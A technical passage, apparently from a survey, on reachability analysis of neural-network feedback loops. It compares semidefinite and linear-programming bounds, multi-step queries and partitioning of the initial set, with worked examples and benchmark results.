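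In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) combine semidefinite and linear programs to get better local bounds. They fit a polytope around the outputs of each hidden layer, solving one semidefinite program per facet, and use linear programs over this polytope to bound the inputs of the next layer. The facet directions include each neuron's axis and the directions that the next weight matrix amplifies most. They call the looseness of interval arithmetic a wrapping effect too, one that builds up from layer to layer within a single pass through the network.

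### More relations between neurons

Khalife and colleagues also use a stronger form of coupling, taken from a complete description of repeated ReLUs that Noori and colleagues published in 2025. It works like the products of slacks that describe a polytope. Each neuron has two nonnegative quantities, $y_i$ and $y_i - v_i$, and the product of any two of these is nonnegative, even when they belong to different neurons.

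Reach-SDP's coupling inequality turns out to be a sum of two of these products. Expanding it and using $y_i^2 = v_i y_i$ for both neurons gives

$$(y_j - y_i)(v_j - v_i) - (y_j - y_i)^2 = y_j\,(y_i - v_i) + y_i\,(y_j - v_j).$$

In the stronger form, each product on the right has its own multiplier, and so do $y_i y_j$ and $(y_i - v_i)(y_j - v_j)$, so the optimizer can combine them in more ways. Including these products for all pairs of neurons would take too much computation, so Khalife and colleagues divide the neurons into blocks of at most ten and relate only neurons in the same block.

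They tested the constraints on ACAS Xu, a standard set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The times below are solver times for a single bound, and the last one excludes the work of fitting the polytopes:

| Constraints | Average width of the first output | Time per bound |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons, interval bounds | 182.2 | 8.3 s |
| With products between neurons | 128.2 | 239 s |
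| With products and fitted polytopes | 93.1 | 258 s |

Tools that do not use semidefinite programs were much faster but gave looser bounds. α-CROWN, which bounds the network by linear functions, took 3.1 seconds per network and gave an average width of 373.3. NNV, which propagates a type of polytope called a star set, took 5.9 seconds and gave an average width of 332.0. In the deepest hidden layer, the polytopes made the local bounds 61.9 percent narrower than interval arithmetic did. Passing these local bounds to α-CROWN made its output intervals about 33 percent narrower, so the slow part of the computation can also help a faster method.

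For smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, the constraints need improvement because no quadratic equation describes the curve exactly. Khalife and colleagues sample points on and off the curve and fit quadratic inequalities that separate them. Samples alone don't prove that an inequality holds, so they check each one by replacing the curve with polynomials that have known error limits. A solver then searches for a sum-of-squares certificate, which proves that an expression is nonnegative by writing it in terms of squares. For inputs between $-20$ and 20, this procedure produced eight inequalities, to which they add $1 - y^2 \ge 0$.

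They compared these nine constraints with two generic ones on 2,700 random networks in 27 sizes. The generic constraints gave output intervals that were 38.7 to 94.8 percent wider on average, depending on the network's size. α-CROWN's intervals were up to 24.5 percent tighter on narrow networks, but up to 26.6 percent wider on networks with 64 neurons per layer. The extra constraints slow the computation in large networks. With 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons, the average time rose from 17.6 to 378 seconds.

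None of these experiments follows a neural feedback loop through time. One of the networks is a controller, with 27 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and 4 outputs, but the analysis stops at its outputs. The new bounds on those outputs were 6.4 percent tighter than NNV's and 1.2 percent tighter than α-CROWN's. The paper's only closed loop is a car's active suspension, which has a saturating control force and no neural network. The ellipsoid computed for this loop, which trajectories never leave, lies inside the one from an older description of saturation.

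How much a feedback loop would gain is therefore unknown, but even a moderate improvement could be valuable if it compounds. On ACAS Xu, the products between neurons reduced the widths by a factor of 1.4. If a loop gained the same factor at every step, its sets would be 7.5 times narrower after six steps. The computing time also adds up, since an octagon over six steps requires 48 bounds. These would take more than three hours at 239 seconds each, compared with less than seven minutes at 8.3 seconds each.

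### Several steps in one program

Better constraints reduce relaxation loss, but the next step still treats the extra corners of a box as possible states. An engineer can avoid this by computing each box directly from the initial set, without the intermediate sets. In the rotating example, two steps rotate the upright square by 90 degrees, which maps it onto itself. A box computed directly in this example never has more than twice the exact area, however many steps it covers.

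*One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) compares the recursive approach with the one-shot approach, which joins $t$ copies of the loop into one deep network and bounds its output over the initial set. The paper proves that one-shot bounds are never looser than recursive bounds if the method constrains each layer separately. Linear programs with the triangle relaxation and exact methods based on mixed-integer programs meet this condition. The result holds because every candidate solution of the one-shot problem is also a candidate for the recursive problem, which has additional candidates that pass through unreachable intermediate states.

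The main test was a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables and steps of 0.05 seconds. A network with two layers of 100 neurons approximated the whole closed loop, including the predictive controller, so the bounds apply to this network and do not account for its error in modeling the cart. With box-shaped sets computed by linear programs, the recursive method's sets became too large to be useful within eight steps, while the one-shot method's sets remained informative for 30 steps. Chen and colleagues show this in plots but do not report the sets' volumes. Computing eight steps took 161.3 seconds with the one-shot method, about 52 times as long as the 3.1 seconds the recursive method took.

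A second test kept the controller as a separate network, added disturbances and used a less computationally demanding method that propagates linear bounds backward through the network. The one-shot sets were again tighter but took 2.22 seconds to compute, compared with 1.01 seconds for the step-by-step sets, and both became too conservative after three steps. Skipping the intermediate sets removes the wrapping effect but not the relaxation loss.

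Chen and colleagues also found that, on a network that models an oscillator, propagating linear bounds forward gave looser sets over two steps at once than over one step at a time. When they used linear programs on the same oscillator, the one-shot sets were tighter, but the difference shrank when they replaced boxes with four facets with polytopes with eight.

### Why the semidefinite program needs an extra fact

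Their theorem does not cover Reach-SDP, whose coupling multipliers link neurons in different layers. Without coupling multipliers it can fail as well, and two steps of the two-neuron loop are enough to show this. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the outputs in the first step and $y_3$ and $y_4$ those in the second. Consider two points:

| | $x_0$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $x_1$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
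| First point | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.5625 |
| Second point | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.3125 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 |

Neither point is possible for real ReLUs, but every fact about the initial set and the individual neurons holds on average over the two points. By the averaging argument used for one step, no choice of multipliers can prove a bound on $x_2$ below 0.625. Bounding one step at a time gives 0.25, and the exact bound is 0.0625.

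The step-by-step analysis gives a tighter bound because it multiplies two results. It first proves $x_1 \le 0.5$ and $x_1 \ge -0.5$, and the next program uses the product of their slacks, $0.25 - x_1^2 \ge 0$. A combined program adds known inequalities with constant weights, so it cannot form this product. If the engineer adds the product as an extra inequality, the combined program can repeat any step-by-step proof by setting the earlier step's multipliers to zero, so its bound is never looser than the step-by-step bound. Ellipsoids don't need the extra inequality, because the first program already proves the single quadratic inequality that the second one uses.

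The matrix grows with each step the program covers. For the preprint's double integrator, a combined program for all six steps needs a $105 \times 105$ matrix and 5,151 coupling multipliers, compared with $20 \times 20$ and 136 for one step. A combined program for the quadrotor's ten steps would need a $707 \times 707$ matrix and 244,650 coupling multipliers.

Polynomial optimization generalizes the S-procedure by allowing the weights that multiply the inequalities to be polynomials in the state and the neurons' outputs. This enlarges the matrix, since each row now stands for a product of variables. With 19 variables and all products of two, the matrix grows from 20 rows to 210. Sparse versions of the method split it into smaller matrices, using the fact that most variables never appear together in a constraint. *Reachability analysis of neural feedback loops using sparse polynomial optimisation*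 (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) applies this approach to control loops, and *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) applies it to networks alone.

### Longer queries only where they help

Long combined programs take a lot of computation and short ones give loose bounds, so later work mixes the two. In *TTT*, Sidrane and Tumova (2024) use a time budget to set the mixture. Their algorithm computes the sets at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, each directly from the initial set, until it estimates that a longer query would exceed the budget. It then covers the rest of the horizon in jumps of the length it has reached. Starting with the longest queries the budget allows keeps the early sets tight, which matters because early errors have the most time to grow.

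Sidrane and Tumova tested the algorithm on three nonlinear systems: a pendulum, a car with two different controllers, and TORA, an oscillating cart that a rotating mass brings to rest. They computed the reachable sets with mixed-integer programs. The algorithm reached about the same error as an earlier schedule that its designers had tuned by hand, in 20 to 70 percent less time. The earlier schedule already contained multi-step queries, so this comparison measures the benefit of better scheduling. A larger budget usually reduced the error. They measured error against a box around one million simulated samples, because they could not compute the exact sets.

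Jumping $m$ steps at a time is not enough to prove a reach-avoid property. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) points out that queries of $m$ steps yield sets only at multiples of $m$, so a trajectory could hit an obstacle in between undetected. The analysis therefore also needs shorter queries for the intermediate steps.

Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, use the safety constraints to choose which sets to refine. A set can be far too large and still do no harm if it avoids the forbidden regions, so their algorithm, CARV, takes single steps until a set touches one. It then recomputes that set from an earlier one with a multi-step query, up to a maximum length. If the new set avoids the forbidden regions, CARV returns to single steps. Otherwise, it stops without a proof.

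One test was a double integrator over 30 steps of 0.2 seconds, with a network of 60 neurons. The single-step set violated a constraint at step 5, so going one step at a time could not verify the loop. The other test was a ground robot with three state variables that had to pass two round obstacles within 52 steps. Rober and How compared CARV with three alternatives, including partitioning, a third remedy that splits the initial set into cells:

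| Method | Double integrator | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| CARV | 3.11 s | 9.32 s |
| Fixed mixture of short and long queries | 1.77 s, not verified | 9.71 s, not verified |
| Every set directly from the initial set | 29.42 s | out of memory |
| Partitioning | 20.79 s | 540.10 s |

The fixed mixture took about as long as CARV on the robot, but it refined sets that were already safe, while some sets that needed refinement stayed too loose. The maximum query length made little difference to CARV once it was long enough for the problem. But these loops have only two and three state variables, and a doctoral proposal in MIT Communication Lab's *Annotated PhD Thesis Proposal* (2025) lists efficient verification of high-dimensional loops over long horizons as still unsolved.

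CARV bounds the network by linear functions, but Reach-SDP could use CARV's strategy too. When a check fails, the engineer needs a tighter bound only for the facet that faces the violated constraint. In the conference version's double integrator, for example, a failed check of $p \le 5$ at step 2 would require one more semidefinite program covering both steps, with an $87 \times 87$ matrix instead of the usual $45 \times 45$. The other facets could keep their existing offsets.

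## Splitting the initial set

Partitioning applies the same one-step program to smaller sets. The engineer divides the initial set into cells, runs the analysis from each cell through all the steps, and takes the union of the results at each step.

The union is still an over-approximation. If the cells $C_1, \dots, C_M$ cover $\mathcal{X}_0$, then

$$\mathcal{R}_t(\mathcal{X}_0) = \bigcup_i \mathcal{R}_t(C_i) \subseteq \bigcup_i \bar{\mathcal{R}}_t(C_i).$$

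The equality holds because every trajectory starts in some cell, and the inclusion holds because each computed set contains the reachable set of its own cell. The cells may overlap but must together cover the whole initial set.

The engineer can check the reach-avoid property separately for each cell, because the union of the computed reachable sets lies inside the goal and misses the avoid sets exactly when every cell's set does. A cell that passes needs no further work. If a cell fails, the engineer can split it again or simulate from a few states inside it. If a simulated trajectory violates the property, the property is false and no further splitting is needed.

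### Why small cells give tighter bounds

Relaxation loss arises only at neurons whose input changes sign within the current set. Splitting the set into smaller cells reduces the number of such neurons per cell. In a loop with two state variables, a first-layer neuron switches between on and off along a straight line. A line passes through at most $2k-1$ cells of a $k \times k$ grid, so the neuron switches in at most 7 of the 16 cells of a $4 \times 4$ grid and at most 31 of the 256 cells of a $16 \times 16$ grid. Neurons in deeper layers switch along bent lines, which also miss most cells of a fine grid.

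Smaller cells also reduce the error from neurons that do switch within a cell. If a neuron's input ranges from $-r$ to $r$, the triangle that bounds its output is $r/2$ high at input zero, where the true output is 0. Halving the cell's width roughly halves both $r$ and this error.

The loop with two identical neurons, $x^+ = 0.25x + \max(0,x) - \max(0,x)$, shows what a single cut can do. Without coupling multipliers, the program turned $[-1, 1]$ into $[-0.5, 0.5]$, twice the width of the exact set. Now cut the interval at zero. In the right cell, $[0, 1]$, the slacks are $x$ and $1-x$. The lower bound follows from

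$$\left(y_2 - y_1 - 0.25x - \tfrac{1}{12}\right) + \tfrac34\,x(1-x) + 3\left(xy_2 - y_2^2\right) + (y_1 - x) = -3\left(y_2 - \tfrac{x}{2} - \tfrac16\right)^2,$$

which proves $x^+ \ge -\tfrac{1}{12}$. The upper bound follows from

$$\left(0.25x + y_1 - y_2 - \tfrac14\right) + \tfrac14\,x(1-x) + \left(xy_1 - y_1^2\right) + (y_2 - x) = -\left(y_1 - \tfrac{x}{2} - \tfrac12\right)^2,$$

which proves $x^+ \le \tfrac14$. The left cell is the mirror image, so its interval is $[-\tfrac14, \tfrac{1}{12}]$. The union is $[-\tfrac14, \tfrac14]$, the exact reachable set.

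Each cell's own bound is still loose, though. States in the right cell can only move to $[0, \tfrac14]$, but the computed interval extends below zero to $-\tfrac{1}{12}$. The union hides this excess because the left cell covers the same states. At the next step, however, the right cell's interval contains zero again, and both neurons can switch:

| Half-width of the union at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
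|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| One cut at zero | 1 | 0.25 | 0.073 | 0.036 |
| One cut at zero, with local bounds | 1 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.016 |

The last row equals the exact half-width. Without local bounds, the union is 17 percent too wide after two steps and more than twice the exact width after three. After that, the excess doubles at every step, as it did without the cut.

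Local bounds prevent this. No input in the right cell is negative, so the engineer can replace both neurons by $y_i = x$. The program then returns $[0, \tfrac14]$. The neurons are always on in this interval too, so every later step is exact. The engineer therefore has to recompute the local bounds for each cell and each step. Bounds from the whole initial set would remain valid in every cell, but they would not show that the neurons no longer switch between on and off.

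Splitting can decide a check that leaves no slack. In the conference version's double integrator example, full braking brings the corner $(4, 1.5)$ to exactly the position limit of 5. If the network's raw output stays below $-1$ throughout a small cell at that corner, the clipping neurons have a fixed state, the input is $-1$ everywhere in the cell, and the program's position bound for the next step is exactly 5. If the network brakes any less at the corner, the next position exceeds 5 and the check fails however many cells are used.

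### What cells do to the wrapping effect

Splitting the initial set into cells reduces the wrapping effect but does not stop it from growing. For the plant that rotates the plane by 45 degrees per step, a single upright box doubled the area in the first step. With $k$ cells per axis, the small boxes extend past the rotated square only along its edges, and their union exceeds the square's area by a fraction $1/k$. Sixteen cells ($k = 4$) reduce the excess from 100 percent to 25 percent.

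After eight steps, each cell's box is 16 times as wide as the cell, and the union of the boxes is $1 + 15/k$ times as wide as the exact set. With $k = 4$, the union has about 23 times the exact area, compared with 256 times for a single cell. Bringing the width within 10 percent of the exact width would take $k = 150$, or 22,500 cells.

### Uniform grids

The simplest scheme, which Everett and colleagues describe in their 2021 journal article, cuts every axis into equal parts. The engineer chooses the number of parts for each axis and runs Reach-LP or Reach-SDP from each cell of the grid. The algorithm stops when it has processed every cell, so the engineer has to guess in advance how fine the grid should be.

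The computing time is proportional to the number of cells. For five steps of the double integrator, Reach-LP took 0.23 seconds with one cell, 0.86 with four and 3.31 with 16. With 16 cells instead of one, Reach-SDP's error was about 17 times smaller and its runtime about 16 times longer.

A grid splits all regions equally finely, including cells whose sets are already tight. In the conference paper that preceded the journal article, Everett and colleagues listed the best partitioning scheme for closed loops as an open question.

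### Simulations as a guide

The journal article also adapts a greedy scheme that Everett, Habibi and How had designed for networks without a plant. It uses simulations to decide which cell to cut next:

1. Draw random starting states, simulate them through all the steps, and record the smallest box around the simulated states at each step.
2. Run the reachability method once from the whole initial set and put the result on a list.
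3. Take from the list the cell whose computed set extends farthest beyond the simulated box.
4. If that cell's sets lie inside the simulated boxes at every step, accept them. Otherwise cut the cell in half, run the method from both halves and add the results to the list.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the list is empty or the scheme reaches a limit on time or on the number of runs, then return the union of all accepted and remaining sets.

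The result is valid even if the simulations miss some reachable states, because the simulations only influence where the scheme cuts, and the reachability method computes every set in the union. A cell inside the simulated boxes can't enlarge the overall bounding box, so refining that cell would not improve the box.

An earlier simulation-guided method by Xiang, Tran and colleagues uses cells differently. Everett and colleagues tested a version of it on the double integrator. At each step, this version splits the current set into cells at a resolution of 0.1, bounds the network's output over the cells, and keeps only the overall range of outputs. It then assumes that every output in this range can occur at every state. Error was measured as the computed area divided by the area of a box around simulated states, minus one. It was 70,218 for this method and 1,590 for Reach-LP without any cells.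 Splitting the set tightened the output range, but merging the cells before applying the plant equation discarded the relation between state and input.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is a standard way to choose which cells to split when the goal is to compute a single number, such as a facet's offset. The algorithm computes an upper bound on that number for each cell, and simulating the loop from any initial state gives a value that the loop attains. A cell whose upper bound is below the largest attained value cannot contain the maximum, so the algorithm drops it. It keeps splitting the others until the largest remaining upper bound is within a chosen tolerance of the largest attained value.

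ReachLipBnB, by Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, applies branch and bound to neural feedback loops. It uses a semidefinite program to compute a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change, and derives its upper bounds from that constant. The stopping rule suits verification because the tolerance limits the remaining conservatism. A reach-avoid check can stop earlier, as soon as every upper bound satisfies the constraint.

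### Cutting again at later steps

The schemes above cut only the initial set. In the two-neuron loop, an engineer could instead merge the two intervals after each step and cut the result at zero again. Because the ReLU constraints scale with the state, the union would then be exact at every step with only two cells at a time, even without local bounds. With more state variables, merging encloses the pieces in one simple shape and brings back the wrapping effect. Keeping the pieces separate avoids this, but the number of cells grows.

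*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) describes an algorithm that keeps the pieces separate and splits a box only when it is about to grow too large. The engineer chooses a maximum width $\varepsilon_i$ for each coordinate. At each control step, the algorithm follows a box for a fraction $\gamma$ of the step and measures the factor $C$ by which its width relative to these maximums changes. It then estimates the width at the end of the step as $C^{1/\gamma}$ times the width at the start.

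Suppose a box starts at 80 percent of the maximum width and grows by 3 percent in the first tenth of the step. Its estimated width at the end of the step is $0.8 \times 1.03^{10} \approx 1.08$ times the maximum, which is too wide. The algorithm therefore returns to the start of the step, cuts the box in half along each of the $n$ axes, and repeats the test on each of the $2^n$ pieces.

The depth limit $D_p$ sets how many times the algorithm can cut a box, and a second limit, $D_N$, sets how many levels of pieces get their own bounds on the network. Deeper pieces reuse the bounds of a larger piece that contains them, which is valid because those bounds hold throughout the larger piece. With two state variables, $D_p = 6$ and $D_N = 2$ allow up to 4,096 pieces but at most 16 evaluations of the network bounds per step. These evaluations usually take most of the computing time.

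A bound on the size of the boxes explains the two limits. Let $w(t)$ be the largest distance in any coordinate from the true state to either end of the box. Without disturbances, and for a controller that acts continuously,

$$w(t) \le e^{ct}\,w(0) + \frac{\ell\,(e^{ct} - 1)}{c}\,\delta,$$

where $c$ is the rate at which boxes grow, $\ell$ measures how strongly the input affects the state, and $\delta$ is the largest error in the network bounds. Smaller pieces reduce the first term at little cost, but $\delta$ shrinks only if the algorithm also recomputes the network bounds. If $c$ is positive, the first term doubles every $\ln 2 / c$ seconds, and offsetting one doubling takes $2^n$ times as many cells. If $c$ is negative, the effect of the initial width fades with time.

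Harapanahalli and colleagues compared five schemes on the double integrator, with the initial set from the Reach-SDP preprint and a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Each scheme ran once with a coarse setting and once with a fine one:

| Scheme | Setting | Time | Area after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction-guided | $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $D_p = 3$, $D_N = 1$ | 0.079 s | 0.10 |
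| | $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $D_p = 6$, $D_N = 2$ | 0.833 s | 0.0075 |
| Same method, all cuts at the start | $D_p = 2$, $D_N = 2$ | 0.259 s | 0.15 |
| | $D_p = 6$, $D_N = 2$ | 1.466 s | 0.0090 |
| Reach-LP, uniform grid | 4 | 0.212 s | 0.15 |
| | 16 | 3.149 s | 0.010 |
| Reach-LP, greedy | 55 runs | 0.913 s | 0.53 |
| | 205 runs | 2.164 s | 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | tolerance 0.1 | 0.956 s | 0.54 |
| | tolerance 0.001 | 3.681 s | 0.012 |

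With the same depth limits, splitting the set when needed took 43 percent less time than making all the splits at the start, and the final area was 17 percent smaller. The fine Reach-LP grid took almost four times as long as the contraction-guided scheme and gave an area one third larger. The Reach-LP grid setting is probably the number of cells per axis, since raising it from 4 to 16 increases the runtime 15-fold. The two grids would then have 16 and 256 cells.

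The greedy scheme did worse than the uniform grid, partly because every cut makes an earlier run obsolete, so 55 runs leave only 28 cells and 205 runs leave 103. The measure may also disadvantage the greedy scheme. The scheme stops refining cells inside the simulated box, but the table reports the area of the union, including any excess in the box's empty corners.

The adaptive scheme helped less on a vehicle with four state variables and a controller with two layers of 100 neurons. With $D_p = 2$ and $D_N = 1$, it reduced the final volume from 1.99 to 1.69 and the runtime from 1.85 to 1.58 seconds. Improving the network bounds by raising $D_N$ to 2 reduced the volume much more than changing the timing of the cuts did. The volume fell to 0.79, but the runtime rose to 3.33 seconds.

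None of these runs used Reach-SDP, though the cutting rule would work with it if the facets form a box. Reach-SDP would benefit less from the second depth limit, because its semidefinite program contains the whole network and must be solved again for every piece. Only the local bounds could carry over from a larger piece to a smaller one.

### The price in higher dimensions

Cutting each of $n$ axes into $k$ parts produces $k^n$ cells:

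| State variables | 2 parts per axis | 4 parts per axis | 8 parts per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 64 | 4,096 | 262,144 |

Splitting the quadrotor's initial set into four parts along each of its six state variables would mean 4,096 separate analyses. Computing one ellipsoid per step for ten steps would then require 40,960 semidefinite programs, which would take more than 11 hours at one second per program.

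The total computation time depends heavily on the method used for each cell. For a single cell of the quadrotor over two seconds of flight, Everett and colleagues report that Reach-LP took 2.375 seconds with a linear programming solver and 0.110 seconds with an explicit formula that works for boxes. At these rates, 4,096 cells would take 2.7 hours with the solver and 7.5 minutes with the formula.

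Adaptive cuts can't avoid this growth if each cut divides every axis. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) studies loops whose controllers use camera images. Its cart-pole has four state variables, so each bisection splits a cell into 16, and 22 percent of the initial set was still unverified when the computing budget ran out.

Even with fine cells, a loose method can leave much of the initial set unverified. On the mountain car, a benchmark with two state variables, interval arithmetic left 27.49 percent of the initial set unverified, compared with 0.94 percent for linear bounds on the network. On the cart-pole and a pendulum, interval arithmetic verified nothing. Processing the cells in a better order helped less. It cut the number of runs on the mountain car by 22 percent and verified 90 percent of the initial set in 63 seconds instead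 of 76.

The cells can be analyzed in parallel because they share no results. With 64 processors, 64 cells can be analyzed at once, which shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the total computation. In six dimensions, halving the cells again along every axis multiplies their number by 64 and cancels this speedup. Methods that pass a cell through the network by matrix multiplication can also process many cells together on a graphics processor. *BernBRS* (2026), which works backward from a target set to the states that lead there, processes all the pieces of a round in one such pass. Semidefinite programs are harder to combine this way because each needs its own sequence of solver iterations.

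### Cutting only what matters

An engineer can reduce the work further by not splitting every axis. Suppose a neuron's input is $v = x_1 + 0.1x_2 - 0.5$, with $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2. The neuron switches at a value of $x_1$ between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on $x_2$. Cutting $x_1$ into quarters therefore confines the switching to one of the four cells, while cutting $x_2$ into quarters leaves switching in all four.

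*Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies branch and bound to nonlinear neural feedback loops, describes two rules for choosing the axis to cut. One cuts the widest axis, and the other estimates how much each cut would improve the bound, using coefficients that the reachability method has already computed. In this example, the first rule would cut $x_2$, which is the wrong choice because $x_2$ contributes only 0.2 to the range of $v$, while $x_1$ contributes 1. A rule that accounts for sensitivity would cut $x_1$.

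If only two of the quadrotor's six axes need cutting, dividing each into four parts gives 16 cells, compared with 4,096 if all six are divided this way. Everett and colleagues used 16 cells for their quadrotor, so they must have left at least two axes whole, since cutting five takes at least 32 cells. The best choice of axes can change during a run, because a velocity that hardly affects the first step changes the positions at later steps.

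Reach-SDP accepts any polytope, so the cuts need not follow the axes. The engineer can split a cell by adding the line $v = 0$, where a neuron switches, as a facet. The neuron then does not switch within either piece. Cutting along the lines of ten first-layer neurons divides a two-dimensional set into at most 56 pieces and a six-dimensional set into at most 848. *Closing the Loop* therefore also describes rules for choosing which neurons to split. The faster rule estimates the improvement for each neuron and picks the neuron with the largest estimate. The slower rule uses these estimates to select a few candidates, then computes the actual bounds for each.

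*BernBRS* limits the number of pieces by choosing first-layer neurons whose inputs usually stay in a narrow part of their possible range. If the states are spread evenly over a box with side lengths $h_i$, the input to a neuron with weights $w_i$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2/12}$ and a full range of $\sum_i |w_i| h_i$. With equal weights and sides, the ratio of standard deviation to range is $1/\sqrt{12n}$, which falls as the number of dimensions $n$ grows. Splitting on $p$ such neurons gives $2p+1$ pieces, or 21 for ten neurons. The algorithm then keeps splitting until it has processed a fixed number of pieces, and classifies the rest without splitting them, starting with the largest.

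Cutting an ellipsoidal initial set does not produce smaller ellipsoids, so the engineer can describe each piece by the original ellipsoid's inequality together with $(x_i - \alpha)(\beta - x_i) \ge 0$, which restricts coordinate $i$ to the range from $\alpha$ to $\beta$. The extra inequality adds one multiplier to the matrix for the current set but does not enlarge the matrix condition. From the next step on, each piece has its own ellipsoid, and the program returns to its original form.

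## Reach-SDP against linear programming

Everett, Habibi and How designed Reach-LP to process each cell quickly, because splitting a set into thousands of cells is otherwise impractical. Like Reach-SDP, it works one time step and one facet direction at a time, but it bounds the network's output between linear functions of the state and solves a linear program instead of a semidefinite one.

### Two linear bounds on the controller

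The linear functions come from CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues published in 2018 for networks without a plant. CROWN begins with single neurons. If a neuron's input $v$ lies between $\ell < 0$ and $\bar v > 0$, its output $y$ satisfies

$$\alpha v \;\le\; y \;\le\; \frac{\bar v\,(v - \ell)}{\bar v - \ell}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, as in the local bounds that Hu and colleagues proposed. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. CROWN fixes the slope in advance. A common rule sets it to 1 if the input range reaches farther above zero than below, and to 0 otherwise. Neurons that don't switch within the current set need no bounding lines.

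CROWN then combines these lines by substitution, working back from the last layer to the first. Suppose the control input is $2y_1 - 3y_2$. An upper bound on it uses the upper line for $y_1$, whose weight is positive, and the lower line for $y_2$, whose weight is negative. The result depends on $v_1$ and $v_2$, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and the same substitution removes that layer too. Once only the state is left, each control input $u_j$ has two bounds:

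$$\underline{k}_j^\top x + \underline{d}_j \;\le\; u_j \;\le\; \bar k_j^\top x + \bar d_j.$$

CROWN also needs the range of every neuron's input, which it finds by applying the same procedure to each layer in turn.

### From the bounds to a facet

For a facet direction $a$, the quantity to maximize is

$$a^\top x^+ = a^\top (Ax + c) + \sum_j (a^\top B)_j\, u_j.$$

Reach-LP inserts the upper bound on $u_j$ if the coefficient $(a^\top B)_j$ is positive, because a larger input then pushes the state farther in the direction $a$, and the lower bound if it is negative. In the double integrator, $B$ is $(0.5, 1)$, so Reach-LP uses the upper bound for the direction $(1, 0)$, where the coefficient is $0.5$, and the lower bound for $(1, -1)$, where it is $-0.5$.

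After this choice, the right-hand side is a linear function of the state, $m^\top x + n$. Its maximum over the current polytope is the facet's offset:

$$b = \max_{Hx \le h}\; m^\top x + n.$$

This linear program has only as many variables as the plant has states, however large the network is. If the current set is a box with center $q$ and half-widths $\varepsilon_i$, no solver is necessary, because the maximum lies at a corner:

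$$b = m^\top q + \sum_i \varepsilon_i |m_i| + n.$$

Everett and colleagues added this formula in their journal article, along with versions for other norm balls.

The bounds on $u_j$ depend on $x$, so they keep the relation between state and input that the simulation-guided method of Xiang, Tran and colleagues discarded. Everett and colleagues also tested a variant that discards this relation and uses only the smallest and largest inputs from CROWN. On the double integrator, the variant took about as long as Reach-LP, but the error rose from 1,590 to 654,556.

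### The small loops again

In the loop with two identical neurons, $x^+ = 0.25x + \max(0,x) - \max(0,x)$ with $x \in [-1, 1]$, each neuron satisfies $\alpha x \le y_i \le (x+1)/2$. With $\alpha = 0$, the control input satisfies

$$-\frac{x+1}{2} \;\le\; u \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2}.$$

The largest next state is then $0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25$, and the smallest is $-0.25 - 0.5 = -0.75$, both at $x = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the mirror image, $[-1.25, 0.75]$. Both intervals have width 2. The semidefinite program returned an interval of width 1 without coupling multipliers and 0.5, the exact width, with them. After a second step, the three widths are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.125, in the same order.

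All of the gap between 2 and 1 comes from fixing the slope in advance. For a general slope of the second neuron's lower line, the upper bound on the next state is

$$\max_{-1 \le x \le 1} \left[0.25x + \frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha x\right] = 0.5 + |0.75 - \alpha|,$$

which falls to 0.5 at $\alpha = 0.75$. The semidefinite program found this slope by itself. Its proof of $x^+ \le 0.5$ gave the inequality $y_2 \ge x$ a weight of $\tfrac34$ and $y_2 \ge 0$ a weight of $\tfrac14$, and together these say $y_2 \ge 0.75x$. A slope of 0.25 for the first neuron does the same for the lower end of the interval. Methods that optimize the slopes, such as α-CROWN, can therefore match the program without coupling multipliers on this loop. They can't go below a width of 1, because no linear bound on a single neuron expresses that the two neurons agree.

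The other loop, $x^+ = \max(0,x) - 0.75x$ with $x \in [-1, 3]$, shows that Reach-LP is sometimes the tighter method. Its upper line is $y \le 0.75(x+1)$, which gives the exact bound $x^+ \le 0.75$, while the basic semidefinite program proves only $x^+ \le 0.875$. For the lower bound, the slope rule picks $\alpha = 1$ and Reach-LP returns $-0.25$, while the basic semidefinite program returns the exact value, 0. With local bounds, the semidefinite program computes both bounds exactly.

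### The two comparisons from 2021

Everett and colleagues compared the methods on the 2020 double integrator in their conference paper and again in the journal article. Both times, they generated the training data as in the Reach-SDP preprint but used a smaller network, with two hidden layers of five neurons each. The analysis covered five steps, and the partitioned versions divided the initial set into 16 cells.

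The error is again the computed set's excess area relative to the smallest upright box around sampled states, so an error of 206 means the set has 207 times the area of that box.

| Method | Conference: time | Conference: error | Journal: time | Journal: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 s | 206 | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 347.14 s | 19.35 | 670.26 s | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 s | 848 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
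| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 9.87 s | 19.87 | 0.263 s | 34 |

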